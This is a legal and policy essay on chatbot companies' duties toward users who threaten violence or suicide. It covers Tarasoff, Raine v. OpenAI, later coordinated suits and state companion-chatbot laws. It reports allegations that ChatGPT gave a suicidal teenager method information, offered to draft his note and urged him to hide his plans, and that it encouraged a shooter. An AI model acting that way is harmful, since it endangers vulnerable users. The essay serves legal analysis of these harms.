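Lior thinks courts should adapt *Tarasoff* to AI companies, but only narrowly. In *AI is already helping people plan mass shootings* (2026), she proposes a duty that arises only when an AI system has flagged a user's behaviour and humans have reviewed it, starting with the most serious and credible threats. The company could then restrict the account or, in extreme cases, alert the authorities or an emergency contact.

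She argues on moral grounds that someone who has special knowledge of a serious threat and can act on it shouldn't be free to ignore it. She adds that the duty would be easier to justify for an AI company than for a therapist. *Tarasoff* requires therapists to break a strict professional confidence, while American technology companies have much weaker duties of confidentiality.

Lior also sees a practical advantage for the courts. Suits against AI companies often stall on whether a chatbot is a product, a service or speech, and on whether anyone can show a defect in a system whose workings are obscure. A negligence claim based on a flagged account raises more familiar questions, such as who at the company knew about the danger and what a careful company would have done next.

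American law already has a similar rule for child sexual abuse material. Companies must report it to a national clearinghouse once they know about it, but they don't have to look for it. OpenAI made 126,597 of these reports in the first half of 2026. Such a rule is harder to apply to threats of violence because a reviewer has to judge what the user is likely to do, not just recognise an illegal image.

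### Objections and replies

OpenAI's best legal argument is that it has no therapeutic relationship with its users. According to LMU Newsroom, Colin Doyle of Loyola Law School said of the Tumbler Ridge suits that American law generally disfavours holding a company responsible for other people's independent acts. The ruling on the campus police in *Tarasoff* is an awkward precedent for Lior. The police had no duty to protect Tarasoff, even though they knew about the danger and had Poddar in custody. OpenAI's reviewers looked into Van Rootselaar's account, but they weren't treating her.

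One reply is that courts create duties as a matter of policy. The *Tarasoff* court wrote that legal duties "are not discoverable facts of nature", and it left open whether foreseeable harm could be enough without a special relationship. But California's highest court largely ruled that out in 2021, in a case about a taekwondo coach who had abused young athletes, when it held that foreseeability and public policy can limit a duty to protect but can't create one by themselves. Lior's proposal therefore needs a court to recognise a new special relationship between a chatbot company and its users, or a legislature to impose the duty by statute.

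The law's reluctance to punish inaction matters much less if the company helped to create the danger. The families therefore also allege that GPT-4o encouraged Van Rootselaar, and the Soelberg suits focus on what ChatGPT said to Soelberg. These claims don't depend on *Tarasoff*, but they require proof that the conversations helped to cause the violence. This is hard to prove because, as the law professor Eric Goldman points out in Michigan Public, it is often unclear what leads someone to commit an atrocity.

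The flags are also unreliable. Therapists predict violence badly even after months with a patient, and a reviewer has only the text. People write crime fiction, vent about their bosses and ask about shootings in the news. As with suicide plans, real cases are so rare that most flags would be false alarms. In response, Lior would require human review before any duty arises. Reviewers would catch the obvious mistakes, but they are not clinicians and would still have to guess about the rest. A court could judge them by the standard *Tarasoff* set for therapists, which requires reasonable care rather than correct predictions.

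Liability would also push companies to report too much. If OpenAI could lose a lawsuit for staying silent but not for calling the police, its lawyers would tell it to call whenever they were in doubt. Therapists face some pressure in the other direction, since at least one psychiatrist has been held liable for breaching confidentiality after giving a *Tarasoff* warning. This weakens Lior's point about confidentiality. Weak privacy rules make it easier to impose a duty to warn on chatbot companies, but they also leave those companies without the main thing that stops therapists from warning too readily.

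The *Tarasoff* court could accept the risk of unnecessary warnings partly because a warning to one named person does limited harm. A police visit can do much more harm, as critics of 988's involuntary dispatches have documented. A duty on AI companies would be safer if they could meet it with milder steps when those are enough, and if they were liable for careless reports as well as for carelessly failing to report.

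Michael Geist, a Canadian law professor, worries most about surveillance. In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting* (2026), he argues that a reporting duty would encourage companies to watch users more closely, and that the same logic would apply to email, text messages and documents stored online. He would instead require companies to publish their standards for escalating a case and yearly totals of their disclosures to the police. He thinks we should judge OpenAI by whether it had a sound process and followed it. Tim Marple, a former member of OpenAI's investigations team, wants mandatory reporting laws because the companies that profit from the chatbots are currently the only ones checking their safety.

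The surveillance objection is weaker against a duty limited to flagged and reviewed accounts, because OpenAI already scans conversations and has people read some of them. The duty would mainly change what happens after a reviewer reads something alarming. But it could tempt companies to stop monitoring conversations to avoid learning anything that would trigger it. Lior expects courts to reject such wilful blindness now that the danger is well known. A law requiring companies to scan conversations would prevent it, but in the United States that could make the companies agents of the state and raise problems under the Fourth Amendment, which restricts government searches.

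Geist's proposal is also compatible with a narrow duty. Published standards and totals would let courts see what careful companies do and let the public see how often police visit innocent people. But if transparency were the only requirement, a company could publish a very high threshold, follow it, and leave a threatened person with no claim.

Finally, people may stop confiding. The therapists in *Tarasoff* made this argument, and Poddar never returned to therapy after the police questioned him. When OpenAI disclosed in 2025 that it might report users who threatened others, many were furious, according to Al-Sibai. If a user with violent thoughts stops talking about them, or moves to a model that runs on his own computer, nobody will be able to talk him down or warn anyone.

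There is some weak evidence that this harm occurs in therapy. In 2014 the economist Griffin Edwards compared states before and after they adopted these laws, and found about 5% more homicides where the duty to warn was mandatory. Patients may have hidden violent thoughts, or therapists may have avoided dangerous patients. But few killers are in therapy when they kill, so a 5% rise in all homicides seems too large to come from changes in therapy alone, and something else about those states may explain part of it. No comparable study exists for chatbots. A narrow, published rule would probably frighten away fewer users than a vague one, because people could see that angry or dark thoughts alone would not bring the police.

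On balance, a narrow duty is easiest to defend when a company's own trained reviewers have concluded that a user is seriously dangerous to other people. The company no longer has to search through millions of conversations to find the case, and the remaining question is whether it may do nothing after carefully considering it.

### Why threats to oneself are different

None of this settles what a company owes a user who may harm only themselves. A warning would have alerted Tarasoff to a danger she didn't know about and given her a chance to protect herself, but someone with suicidal thoughts already knows about the danger. If the company tells anyone else, it reveals private information about the person it is trying to protect and may make them less willing to talk next time.

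California courts distinguished violence against others from self-harm soon after *Tarasoff*. In 1978 an appeals court refused to extend the duty to a psychiatrist who had not told a patient's parents that their daughter was suicidal. It reasoned that the public interest in preventing violence against others can outweigh confidentiality, but that this doesn't apply to self-harm. The psychiatrist still owed his patient competent care, including reasonable steps to prevent her suicide, because he was treating her and not because of *Tarasoff*.

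OpenAI made the same distinction in August 2025, when it said that it might report threats against others but was not referring self-harm cases to the police, because conversations with ChatGPT are so private. Judge Seeborg also noted the difference when he let the suit over Soelberg's suicide proceed separately from the one over his mother's death. A failure-to-warn claim depends on which risks the company knew about, and OpenAI may have known different things about the risk of users hurting others and the risk of users hurting themselves.

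Lior would consider extending the duty she proposes to cover self-harm, and she cites a suit alleging that Google flagged a man's account 38 times in the weeks before his suicide without restricting it. She admits it is hard to say whom the company should notify, and suggests that even adult users might name an emergency contact in advance. Such consent would remove much of the privacy problem, but it wouldn't help users who have nobody to name or who chose a chatbot because they wanted nobody to know.

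Danger to oneself and danger to others can also occur together. Soelberg and Van Rootselaar both killed other people and then themselves, so reviewers who find suicidal thoughts in a conversation should also look for threats against others. But the great majority of suicidal people threaten nobody. If a company reported all of them to the police to catch the few who do, it would cause the harms of involuntary dispatch on a far larger scale than any crisis line does.

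## Raine v. OpenAI and the duty to a suicidal user

Because California's courts have not extended *Tarasoff* to suicide, a family that sues over a user's suicide needs a different legal basis. Matthew and Maria Raine relied mainly on product law when they sued OpenAI and Sam Altman in San Francisco on August 26, 2025, over the death of their 16-year-old son, Adam. He had started using ChatGPT for schoolwork in September 2024 and died on April 11, 2025.

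### What OpenAI's systems allegedly detected

The *First Amended Complaint*, which Edelson PC filed for the family in October 2025, alleges that OpenAI's software scored every message Adam sent for signs of self-harm. It allegedly flagged 377 messages, 181 of them with more than 50% confidence and 23 with more than 90%. The flags rose from two or three a week in December 2024 to more than 20 a week by April. The complaint also alleges that ChatGPT's memory feature had stored Adam's age and his description of ChatGPT as his "primary lifeline".

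The lawyers allege that OpenAI never acted on this information by ending a conversation, bringing in a human or telling Adam's parents, although ChatGPT routinely refused requests for copyrighted books. They also allege that ChatGPT gave Adam information about methods and offered to draft his suicide note. When he wrote that he wanted someone at home to find out and stop him, it allegedly urged him to keep his plans hidden. A 988 counsellor would have done nearly the opposite, since the Lifeline recommends asking a relative to step in as one of its gentler measures.

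It is less clear what anyone at OpenAI knew. In the Tumbler Ridge case employees read the conversations, but the Raines describe monitoring only by software. Their lawyers write that an analysis of whole conversations "would have revealed" the warning signs, which suggests that OpenAI never ran one on Adam's account. The software scored a photograph he uploaded on his last night at 0% for self-harm risk. That score supports the claim that the product was defective, but it weakens any claim that OpenAI knew he was in danger that night.

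The lawyers also rely heavily on two changes to OpenAI's written rules. From 2022, ChatGPT was supposed to refuse to produce content that promotes, encourages or depicts self-harm. In May 2024, five days before launching GPT-4o, OpenAI replaced those guidelines with the Model Spec, its published rulebook for the chatbot. Under the new rules, ChatGPT was supposed to let users feel heard, offer crisis resources and not "change or quit the conversation". In February 2025, OpenAI moved self-harm from its list of prohibited content to a section on taking extra care.

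The 2022 rule was narrower than the ban on any discussion of suicide that the Raines' lawyers describe, and a teenager who confided that he felt suicidal would not obviously have triggered it. Crisis counsellors also stay in the conversation when someone says they are suicidal. The better argument is that OpenAI told ChatGPT to stay without checking that its safeguards would keep working as the conversation went on. In test results OpenAI published in August 2025, GPT-4o scored 100% on handling requests for self-harm instructions when tested with single questions, but 73.5% when tested over several turns.

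### The seven claims

| Claim | What the parents must show | What they could win |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Strict liability for a design defect | ChatGPT was less safe than an ordinary consumer would expect, or the risks of its design outweighed the benefits | Damages for what Adam suffered before he died |
| Strict liability for failure to warn | OpenAI did not adequately warn of a danger it knew about or could have known about | The same |
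| Negligent design | A reasonably careful company would have designed ChatGPT differently | The same |
| Negligent failure to warn | A reasonably careful company would have warned users and their parents | The same |
| Unfair competition | OpenAI's business practices were unlawful, unfair or deceptive | Adam's subscription fees and court orders |
| Wrongful death | OpenAI's wrongful acts caused the death | Damages for the parents' own loss |
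| Survival action | Adam would have had a valid claim if he had lived | The damages he could have claimed |

The parents must also prove that the defect or carelessness was a substantial factor in Adam's death. Only the negligence claims depend directly on what a careful company would have done. OpenAI could lose the strict liability claim over ChatGPT's design even if it had taken as much care as every competitor.

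Clinical rules enter the case indirectly, through the unfair competition claim. The Raines' lawyers argue that ChatGPT practised psychology on Adam without a licence. They add that California generally requires a professional who counsels a minor to involve a parent, which OpenAI never did. They want the court to order OpenAI to notify parents when a child expresses suicidal ideation, verify users' ages and submit to quarterly audits. They also want ChatGPT to automatically end conversations about self-harm or suicide methods, a kind of hard stop that many clinicians oppose.

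### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI answered in November 2025 that Adam's "misuse" of ChatGPT had caused or contributed to his death, according to TechSpot. OpenAI's terms of service prohibit users from asking for advice about suicide or self-harm. The family's lawyer, Jay Edelson, replied that OpenAI was blaming Adam for using ChatGPT "in the very way it was programmed to act" (Carrier Management, 2025).

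Edelson's argument is stronger. In California, misuse defeats a product liability claim only if it was so unusual that the manufacturer could not reasonably have foreseen it. OpenAI had written instructions for conversations about suicide almost a year before Adam died, so it expected them.

OpenAI's other arguments are stronger. It said that ChatGPT had directed Adam to crisis resources and trusted people more than 100 times, and that he had told ChatGPT he was already reaching out to people in his life, according to MLex's *OpenAI answers US chatbot safety complaint from family of Adam Raine* (2025). If reasonable care requires only crisis referrals, OpenAI may have met the standard. But a crisis counsellor whose caller repeatedly ignored the same advice would be expected to try something else.

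Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not to Blame in Teen's Death by Suicide* (2025) adds that Adam reported suicidal thoughts for years before he used ChatGPT. The family's own complaint quotes him saying they began when he was about 11. This history doesn't defeat the claim, because a substantial factor need not be the only cause, but it gives a jury a reason to doubt that ChatGPT caused his death.

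OpenAI says in *Our approach to mental health-related litigation* (2025) that the original complaint quoted Adam's chats selectively. The company gave the court the transcripts under seal, and the family later chose to keep only part of them sealed. Both sides' public accounts are therefore selections from a very long record that a jury would have to read in context.

### From one suit to thirty-three

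In November 2025, the plaintiffs in seven newer suits asked California's courts to coordinate them with the Raines' suit. Coordination puts related suits from different counties before one judge, who handles the shared evidence and legal questions. OpenAI supported the request. The Raines opposed it, as did First County Bank, which had sued over the killing of Suzanne Adams.

Judge Stephen Murphy granted coordination of the cases in a proceeding called the ChatGPT Product Liability Cases, or JCCP 5431. San Francisco County Superior Court's *Order Re* (2026) lists 12 cases. Daily Journal's *OpenAI faces coordinated state cases claiming ChatGPT caused suicides* (2026) reports 13, probably because it includes a case that the lawyers had listed but Murphy left out for lack of proper notice.

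By July there were about two dozen suits. The plaintiffs' lawyers told the court to expect 50 or more, and the litigation could last for years, according to Swift's *OpenAI, Microsoft chatbot harm claims multiply as Calif. judge maps path forward* (2026). The advocacy group Tech Justice Law and its partners filed four more in October. On December 1, The San Francisco Focal's *Lebanese Family Joins San Francisco Lawsuit Against OpenAI Over Teen's Suicide* (2026) reported a total of 33, all before Judge Ethan Schulman.

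One of the October suits concerns Mathias Habib, a 15-year-old from Rabieh, Lebanon, who died in April 2026. His family alleges that ChatGPT drew him into bleak philosophical discussions after he mentioned a book about Marcus Aurelius. They also allege that he expressed suicidal thoughts in late March and that ChatGPT neither ended the conversation nor alerted emergency services. The family's lawyers at Tech Justice Law (2026) say that he had no history of mental health problems and that a police investigation found no family or emotional cause for his death.

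In Habib's case, OpenAI can't point to years of earlier suicidal thoughts as easily as it can in Raine, but it can more easily question whether the conversations caused the death, because there were only a few over three months. It will also find it harder to claim it didn't know the risk, because Adam's parents had already sued it and it had announced stronger safeguards.

As of early December 2026, no court appears to have decided whether OpenAI owes a suicidal user a duty of care. A court would normally address that question when ruling on challenges to the complaints, but Murphy's order paused all such challenges until a coordinating judge took over. KQED's *Families Suing OpenAI Over Deaths Take Their Fight* describes the families as still learning whether the law can hold the company responsible.

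### Product, speech and Section 230

The closest earlier ruling came in *Garcia v. Character Technologies*, a federal suit in Florida over a 14-year-old boy who died by suicide after using Character.AI's companion chatbots. In May 2025, Judge Anne Conway let most of his mother's claims proceed, including negligence. She treated the app as a product for claims about specific design features, according to National Law Review's *California Superior Court Consolidates Product Liability Actions Against OpenAI* (2026). The parties agreed to settle in January 2026, so no appeals court reviewed her decision. It doesn't bind California's courts.

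OpenAI calls ChatGPT a "software-based service" in its filings. If Schulman agrees, the strict liability claims will probably fail, because strict liability covers products. National Law Review shows that judges have split on the same question for social media. In 2023 a California state judge called Facebook a service, while a federal judge in the same state examined each disputed feature separately. The second approach suits ChatGPT better, since a missing age check looks much more like a product defect than a badly worded reply does.

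Even if the families lose on this point, they could still win on negligence, which applies to services as well as products. In March 2026 a California jury found Meta and YouTube negligent in designing features that harmed young users, according to SCOCAblog's *The platform is the product*.

Companies have also argued that liability for a chatbot's words would violate the First Amendment. Conway left the question open. She wrote that she was "not prepared to hold that Character A.I.'s output is speech", Daily Journal reports, but she let the company assert its users' right to receive speech. A California appeals court gave speech strong protection in 1988, when it dismissed a suit against Ozzy Osbourne and his record company over the suicide of a young listener. Unlike Osbourne's songs, which were recorded for a general audience, ChatGPT's replies were written for Adam after he had told it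 about his plans.

Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act is a weaker defence. It protects online services from liability for what other people post, but ChatGPT generates its own replies. OpenAI could argue that the replies derive from users' prompts and other people's writing, but that would require a very broad reading of the statute. Even social media companies, which do publish other people's posts, have had trouble using it against claims about design. Judge Carolyn Kuhl of Los Angeles sent three such cases to trial (Atkins, 2025, *Social Media Apps Must Face Jury After Section 230 Loss*).

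Although these defences are narrowing, companies can still dispute duty, injury and causation, as Mondaq points out. It cites a federal court in New York that dismissed gambling-addiction claims because the state's law required a physical injury. A suicide would meet that requirement, but the requirement could be a problem for plaintiffs such as Mariah Hill and Garrett Works, who sued in October over psychosis that they blame on ChatGPT.

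### When a suicide breaks the chain of causation

OpenAI can also argue that Adam's death was his own independent act. Under California's traditional rule, from a 1960 case, a suicide breaks the chain of causation if the person understood what they were doing and could have stopped themselves, but not if the defendant's negligence produced an impulse they could not control. The Raines would find it hard to prove such an impulse because Adam discussed his plans over several months.

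An intervening act generally doesn't excuse a defendant who was careless because it failed to guard against that act. The exception for hospitals and psychiatrists rests on this principle. If OpenAI had a duty to take reasonable precautions against users' suicides, the principle should apply here too, and the dispute over the intervening act would mostly become a dispute over duty.

### How a counsellor's standard could reach a jury

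The families need a legal basis for holding OpenAI to the 988 policy, because no court will apply it just because it is good policy. Which legal bases are available depends on whether the families accuse OpenAI of causing harm or of failing to prevent it.

Everyone in California must take reasonable care not to injure others. The claim that ChatGPT urged Adam to hide his plans fits this rule, and the foreseeability of harm is then a strong argument for applying it to OpenAI. Crisis-line practice could help a jury see how far the reply fell short. The claim that OpenAI should have alerted his parents concerns a failure to help, and a duty to help normally requires a special relationship.

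California's highest court refused to find such a relationship in a similar case in 1988. Church counsellors had advised a young man who later died by suicide, and they knew he had already attempted it. The court held that knowing about the danger did not by itself oblige them to prevent his death or refer him to a professional. It worried that liability would discourage free and religious counselling. That concern applies less to a company that sells subscriptions, but the decision is still a serious obstacle to any duty to intervene.

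Under the undertaking doctrine, someone who starts to help another person is liable if their carelessness increases the danger, or if that person is hurt because someone relied on the help. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) includes a claim of negligent undertaking, which the Raines' complaint does not. The obvious argument for this claim is that OpenAI took on the task of protecting users when it began scanning their messages for self-harm.

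Scanning alone probably isn't enough. Adam's parents didn't know about it, so they can't have relied on it, and an unread flag left him no worse off than no flag would have. The argument would be stronger if a parent had relaxed their own supervision because OpenAI promised to watch for danger. OpenAI's newer alert features make that easier to imagine. Courts also tend to limit the duty to the task the defendant took on, so a company that promises only to show a hotline number may owe little more than that. As with the proposed duty to report threats, this could tempt companies to monitor less.

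Industry custom helps OpenAI more than the families, because chatbot companies usually make a crisis referral, and ChatGPT did so repeatedly. Crisis lines belong to a different industry, so the families would have to persuade a judge that it is fair to compare chatbots with them. OpenAI's copyright refusals may be more useful evidence for the families, since they show that the company could make ChatGPT decline a request when it wanted to.

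The plaintiffs in four of the first eight cases claim negligence per se, arguing that OpenAI was careless because it broke a protective statute, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *The 12 Cases Consolidated as ChatGPT Product Liability Cases*. All four cite section 401(a) of California's Penal Code, which makes it a crime to deliberately aid, advise or encourage a suicide. One also cites the manslaughter statute. The Raines cite section 401(a) too, but in their unfair competition claim.

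The word "deliberately" is a problem because OpenAI did not want Adam to die, and a court may not treat a chatbot's output as anyone's deliberate act. The statute is also vulnerable on free-speech grounds. In 2014, Minnesota's highest court struck down that state's ban on advising or encouraging suicide but upheld its ban on assisting one. A statute requiring chatbot companies to take a specific precaution would suit this route much better.

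Expert testimony on a safer design looks like the most promising way to introduce crisis-line standards. Law360's *Social Media Giants Must Face Expert Testimony On Harm* (2025) reports that Judge Kuhl let experts testify in the social media litigation as long as they addressed the platforms' design and not their content. An expert in crisis counselling could explain what a safe reply contains and when another person needs to get involved.

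National Law Review points out that a safer design may be hard to prove because even developers can't explain exactly why a model chooses particular words. This is less of a problem for safeguards outside the model, such as age checks or a notice to a parent. California law also helps plaintiffs because once they show that a product's design contributed to an injury, the manufacturer must prove that the design's benefits outweighed its risks.

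But the experts may not support everything the Raines want. A crisis counsellor would probably condemn the advice that Adam keep secrets from his family, then admit under cross-examination that ending the conversation would also have been poor care. Clinicians disagree about this. The Raines cite a September 2025 open letter from a group of clinicians recommending an immediate message that says ChatGPT is not human and cannot give the support the person needs, and urges them to contact 988 or someone they trust.

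The five routes raise different problems of causation and free speech. Section 230 is a weak defence to all of them if the claim concerns ChatGPT's own replies or OpenAI's design.

| Route | Difficulty in proving causation | Exposure to a free-speech defence |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Foreseeability | It shows that OpenAI could expect suicides, but not that ChatGPT contributed to this one | High if the claim targets ChatGPT's words |
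| Undertaking | Somebody must have relied on the monitoring, or it must have increased the danger | Low, because monitoring and alerts are conduct |
| Industry custom | Another crisis referral might have changed nothing | Moderate, because it concerns what ChatGPT should say |
| Negligence per se | The violation itself must have contributed to the death | High if the violation consists of encouragement |
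| Safer design | The safeguard would probably have had to change the outcome | Low for age checks and parental notices, higher for rules about replies |

A parental notice does well on both tests. It doesn't restrict what ChatGPT may say, and Adam's parents could testify about what they would have done if they had known. Notice would be a less convincing safeguard for an adult with no emergency contact, or for a teenager whose parents are part of the danger.

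### The attorney-general suits

On October 14, 2026, the attorneys general of Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia each sued OpenAI in their own state's courts. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) reports that the suits share lawyers and long identical passages. Florida's attorney general had filed a similar suit in June and is also trying to hold Altman personally liable.

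The states mainly accuse OpenAI of saying, sometimes to parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful. They cite its age ratings of 12+ and 13+, its nonprofit origins and a pledge to spend more of its computing power on safety research. Their examples of harm include suicides, violence and dangerous medical advice.

This theory avoids most of the difficulties in the families' cases. The states don't have to show that OpenAI owed anyone a duty of care or fell below a professional standard. Under most consumer-protection laws, an attorney general can win penalties by showing that a company's statements were likely to mislead people, without proving that the statements caused a particular death. It therefore matters much less whether suicide is an independent act. These laws usually cover services as well as products, the First Amendment doesn't protect misleading advertising,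 and Section 230 doesn't cover a company's statements about itself.

The states still have to identify false or misleading statements that mattered to customers. A court may dismiss a general claim that ChatGPT is "trustworthy and reliable" as ordinary sales talk. The pledge about computing power is specific enough to check, but few parents would have relied on it in deciding whether to let a child use ChatGPT. Statements about how well the safeguards protect teenagers are the best target, because parents care about them and internal test results could show whether they were true.

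A win for the states would not establish how a chatbot should respond to a suicidal user. OpenAI could comply with a ban on false claims by promising less and leaving ChatGPT unchanged. A settlement could require safeguards, and the states may hope for one after their settlement with Meta in August. The states' investigations could also help the families. If documents show that OpenAI reassured parents about protections it knew were unreliable, a parent who relied on those assurances would have a much stronger undertaking claim than the Raines would have had.

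## California's SB 243 and other laws requiring crisis protocols

When Adam Raine died in April 2025, no American state had a law in force requiring general chatbots to have a plan for suicidal users. By September 2026, twelve states had passed one (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, *What 12 State ‘Companion Bot’ Laws Demand of AI Providers*, 2026). Several of these laws follow the model of California's *Senate Bill No. 243* (SB 243) (California Legislature, 2025), which took effect on January 1, 2026. SB 243 applies to "operators", the companies that make companion chatbots available to people in California.

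### Whether SB 243 covers ChatGPT

SB 243 defines a companion chatbot as an AI system that gives adaptive, human-like responses and is "capable of meeting a user's social needs", including by having human-like features and being able to sustain a relationship across several conversations. The definition depends on what the system can do, so it matters little that OpenAI built ChatGPT as a general assistant.

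The law exempts bots used only for customer service, business operations, technical assistance and certain kinds of research and productivity work. A bank's help-desk bot would be exempt, but an assistant that comforts a user as well as editing their spreadsheets would not, because comforting users is not one of the listed uses.

Eichen and Leong (2026), in *Chatbot Laws*, expect California's definition of a companion chatbot to cover many general-purpose chatbots. While the bill was pending, Crowell & Moring's *New Calif. Chatbot Bill May Make AI Assistants Into Liabilities* warned that it could cover a mainly commercial chatbot if people could also use it for company. OpenAI could reply that remembering facts about a user isn't the same as sustaining a relationship. No court appears to have decided the point, but ChatGPT is probably a companion chatbot under California law even though nobody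 markets it as one.

### What an operator must do

An operator may let its chatbot engage with users, whatever their age, only if it maintains a protocol for preventing the chatbot from producing suicide or self-harm content. The protocol must require the chatbot to refer users who express suicidal ideation to a crisis service, such as a hotline or crisis text line. The operator must also publish details of the protocol on its website.

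SB 243 is awkwardly worded. An analysis prepared for the California Legislature described a protocol for "addressing" suicidal ideation that a user expresses, but the enacted text refers to preventing suicide content. Read literally, that could include a question about suicide, which is the first thing a 988 counsellor has to ask. Another clause requires operators to report their protocols to "prohibit" chatbot responses about suicidal thoughts or acts. The legislature almost certainly did not mean to ban every such response, since the referral it requires is itself a response about suicidal thoughts. But a cautious company lawyer could read these clauses as a reason to keep the chatbot from discussing suicide at all.

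SB 243 also requires an operator only to "maintain" its protocol, while Washington's later law uses the phrase "maintains and implements". Brian Mishara's study of crisis centers showed that maintaining a protocol can be very different from implementing it. A user suing in California could argue that a company doesn't maintain a protocol its chatbot ignores, but Washington's wording makes that argument unnecessary.

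From July 1, 2027, operators must report each year to the state's Office of Suicide Prevention how many crisis referrals they issued in the previous calendar year and what their protocols are. The reports may not include personal information, and the office will post the data online. According to an analysis for the California Assembly, the July 2025 version of the bill would also have required operators to count how often they detected suicidal ideation and how often the chatbot raised the subject itself. It would have required independent audits of their compliance, with a public summary. The legislature replaced the audits with self-reporting, and the bill lost some supporters as a result.

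A count of referrals is hard to interpret alone. If two companies of similar size report 100,000 and 300,000 referrals, the second may have more users in crisis, a better detector or more false alarms. The dropped count of detections would at least have shown how often a company recognised suicidal ideation and gave no referral. Neither number would show whether anyone called the hotline.

Anyone injured by a violation of SB 243 can sue for a court order, attorney's fees, and the greater of their actual damages or $1,000 per violation. The law also suits families' negligence per se claims better than the criminal ban on encouraging suicide does, because it requires chatbot companies to take a specific precaution.

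The Raines can't use SB 243, since Adam died before it took effect. It might not have helped them much anyway. OpenAI says that ChatGPT directed Adam to crisis resources more than 100 times. NPR's *How Google is drafting AI chatbot laws around the country* (2026) reports that Google gave a similar answer to a lawsuit over the death of Jonathan Gavalas, a 36-year-old in Florida, saying that Gemini had referred him to a crisis hotline. If those accounts are right, both chatbots did the most concrete thing SB 243 requires. A family in a similar case would have to rely on the protocol's other requirement and show that the company had no adequate system for preventing harmful replies.

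Complying with SB 243 won't necessarily protect a company from liability. The law adds to a company's duties under other laws and does not replace them, so a jury in a negligence case could still decide that a careful company would have done more than show a phone number.

### How the other states compare

New York's law took effect first, on November 5, 2025 (Mitrani, *New York's AI Companion Safeguard Law Takes Effect*). Its crisis-protocol section, *Prohibitions and requirements* (New York State Senate, 2025), requires reasonable efforts to detect and address suicidal ideation. The table draws mainly on the statutes and on Eichen and Leong's comparison of all twelve laws.

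| State and start date | Chatbots covered | What triggers the duty | What the operator must do | Who enforces it |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New York, November 2025 | Designed to simulate a sustained relationship | Suicidal ideation or self-harm | Refer the user | Attorney general |
| California, January 2026 | Able to sustain a relationship and meet social needs | Suicidal ideation or self-harm | Refer, prevent suicide content, publish the protocol, report to the state | Injured users |
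| Hawaii, 2026 | Designed to simulate a sustained relationship | Also violence against others | Refer, report to the state | Attorney general |
| Washington, January 2027 | Able to sustain a relationship | Also eating disorders | Refer, prevent harmful content, publish the protocol and referral count | Attorney general and injured users |
| Oregon, January 2027 | Designed to simulate a sustained relationship | Suicidal or self-harm ideation or intent | Refer, intervene further if it continues, publish the protocol and referral count | Injured users |
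| Colorado, January 2027 | Services that mainly simulate conversation | Suicidal ideation or self-harm | Refer, escalate severe or repeated cases, publish, report to the state | Attorney general |
| Connecticut, January 2027 | Able to sustain a relationship | Also violence against others | Refer, follow clinical best practice in repeated cases, publish the protocol | Attorney general |
| Rhode Island, January 2027 | Designed to simulate a sustained relationship | Also violence against others | Refer, report to the state | Attorney general |
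| Georgia, July 2027 | Designed to simulate a sustained relationship | Also eating disorders | Refer, escalate severe or repeated cases, publish | Attorney general |
| Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska, July 2027 | Services that mainly simulate conversation | Suicidal ideation or self-harm | Refer | Attorney general |

The Oregon Legislature's *Senate Bill 1546* (2026) defines an AI companion as a system designed to simulate a relationship by remembering the user, asking unprompted questions about emotional topics, and sustaining a dialogue about personal matters. All three are required. ChatGPT remembers its users and discusses their lives, but OpenAI could argue that the definition excludes it because it generally doesn't ask about emotional topics unprompted. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Comparison Chart* (2026) therefore describes Oregon's scope as narrower than California's or Washington's.

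Unfortunately, this definition gives companies that want to stay outside Oregon's law a reason to avoid follow-up altogether. Crisis centers call suicidal people back because many are still at risk weeks later. But if a chatbot asked a user on Tuesday how they were feeling after a bad conversation on Monday, that question would help bring the chatbot under the law.

The Washington Legislature's *Engrossed Substitute House Bill 2225* (2026) is the most relevant to what the Raines allege. When an operator knows a user is a minor, it must take reasonable measures to stop the chatbot from using certain techniques to prolong an emotional relationship, including encouraging minors to keep information from their parents or to rely exclusively on the chatbot for emotional support.

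The definitions in Colorado, Idaho, Iowa and Nebraska look broadest because they don't require a sustained relationship, but they apply only to services that "primarily" simulate human conversation. A company could argue that its assistant primarily performs tasks. NPR reports that technology companies had heavy input into many state bills, and that some of the laws passed in 2026 exempt most of the popular chatbots. Transformer's *Six states, one playbook* found that several bills have a carve-out for web applications that could exempt Google and Meta.

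### What counts as evidence-based detection

Five states (California, Colorado, Connecticut, Hawaii and Oregon) require evidence-based methods for detecting or measuring suicidal ideation. The California and Oregon statutes that use the phrase don't define it. Eichen and Leong think the requirement in practice rules out simple keyword filters, which miss the many ways people talk about wanting to die.

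The Future of Privacy Forum, a think tank partly funded by technology companies, argues that no single detection method has been established as evidence-based. In *Mandating “Evidence-Based” Suicide Detection in Chatbots*, Hanson writes that the Forum knows of no scalable and universally validated way to predict suicidal intent outside clinical settings. Researchers have tried analysing people's language and sending them short surveys throughout the day, but both methods rely on what people choose to report, and researchers don't agree on which signals best predict suicide.

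Chatbots are better at recognizing suicidal thoughts when users state them directly than when they hint at them. Hanson describes a test in which a user said they had been wondering about death lately, but not how or when it would happen. The chatbot treated this as a philosophical question and gave no crisis resources. Missed cases like this also distort the annual reports, because the count of referrals leaves out users whose suicidal thoughts go unnoticed.

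California's SB 243 requires evidence-based methods for measuring suicidal ideation, not for predicting who will attempt suicide, which Hanson is right that nobody can do reliably. The Columbia scale measures ideation, but researchers validated it on people's answers to its questions, while chatbot companies usually score messages that people wrote for other reasons. A company could have its chatbot ask the Columbia screening questions whenever a message raises concern. That would be easier to defend as evidence-based than an unpublished score, and closer to what a crisis counsellor does.

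It is also unclear what California's requirement applies to. It appears in the section on annual reports, but those reports no longer have to include how much suicidal ideation the operator detected, so the requirement may be a remnant of the earlier bill. If so, it would do little to improve detection during conversations. Oregon's text is clearer because it makes evidence-based detection part of the protocol.

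Detection also raises privacy problems. Classifying a user as suicidal creates health information about them, and Washington's My Health My Data Act restricts how companies use health data they infer. Hanson wants lawmakers to clarify safe harbours, which protect companies from liability under certain conditions, and to consider having people review cases that software may miss.

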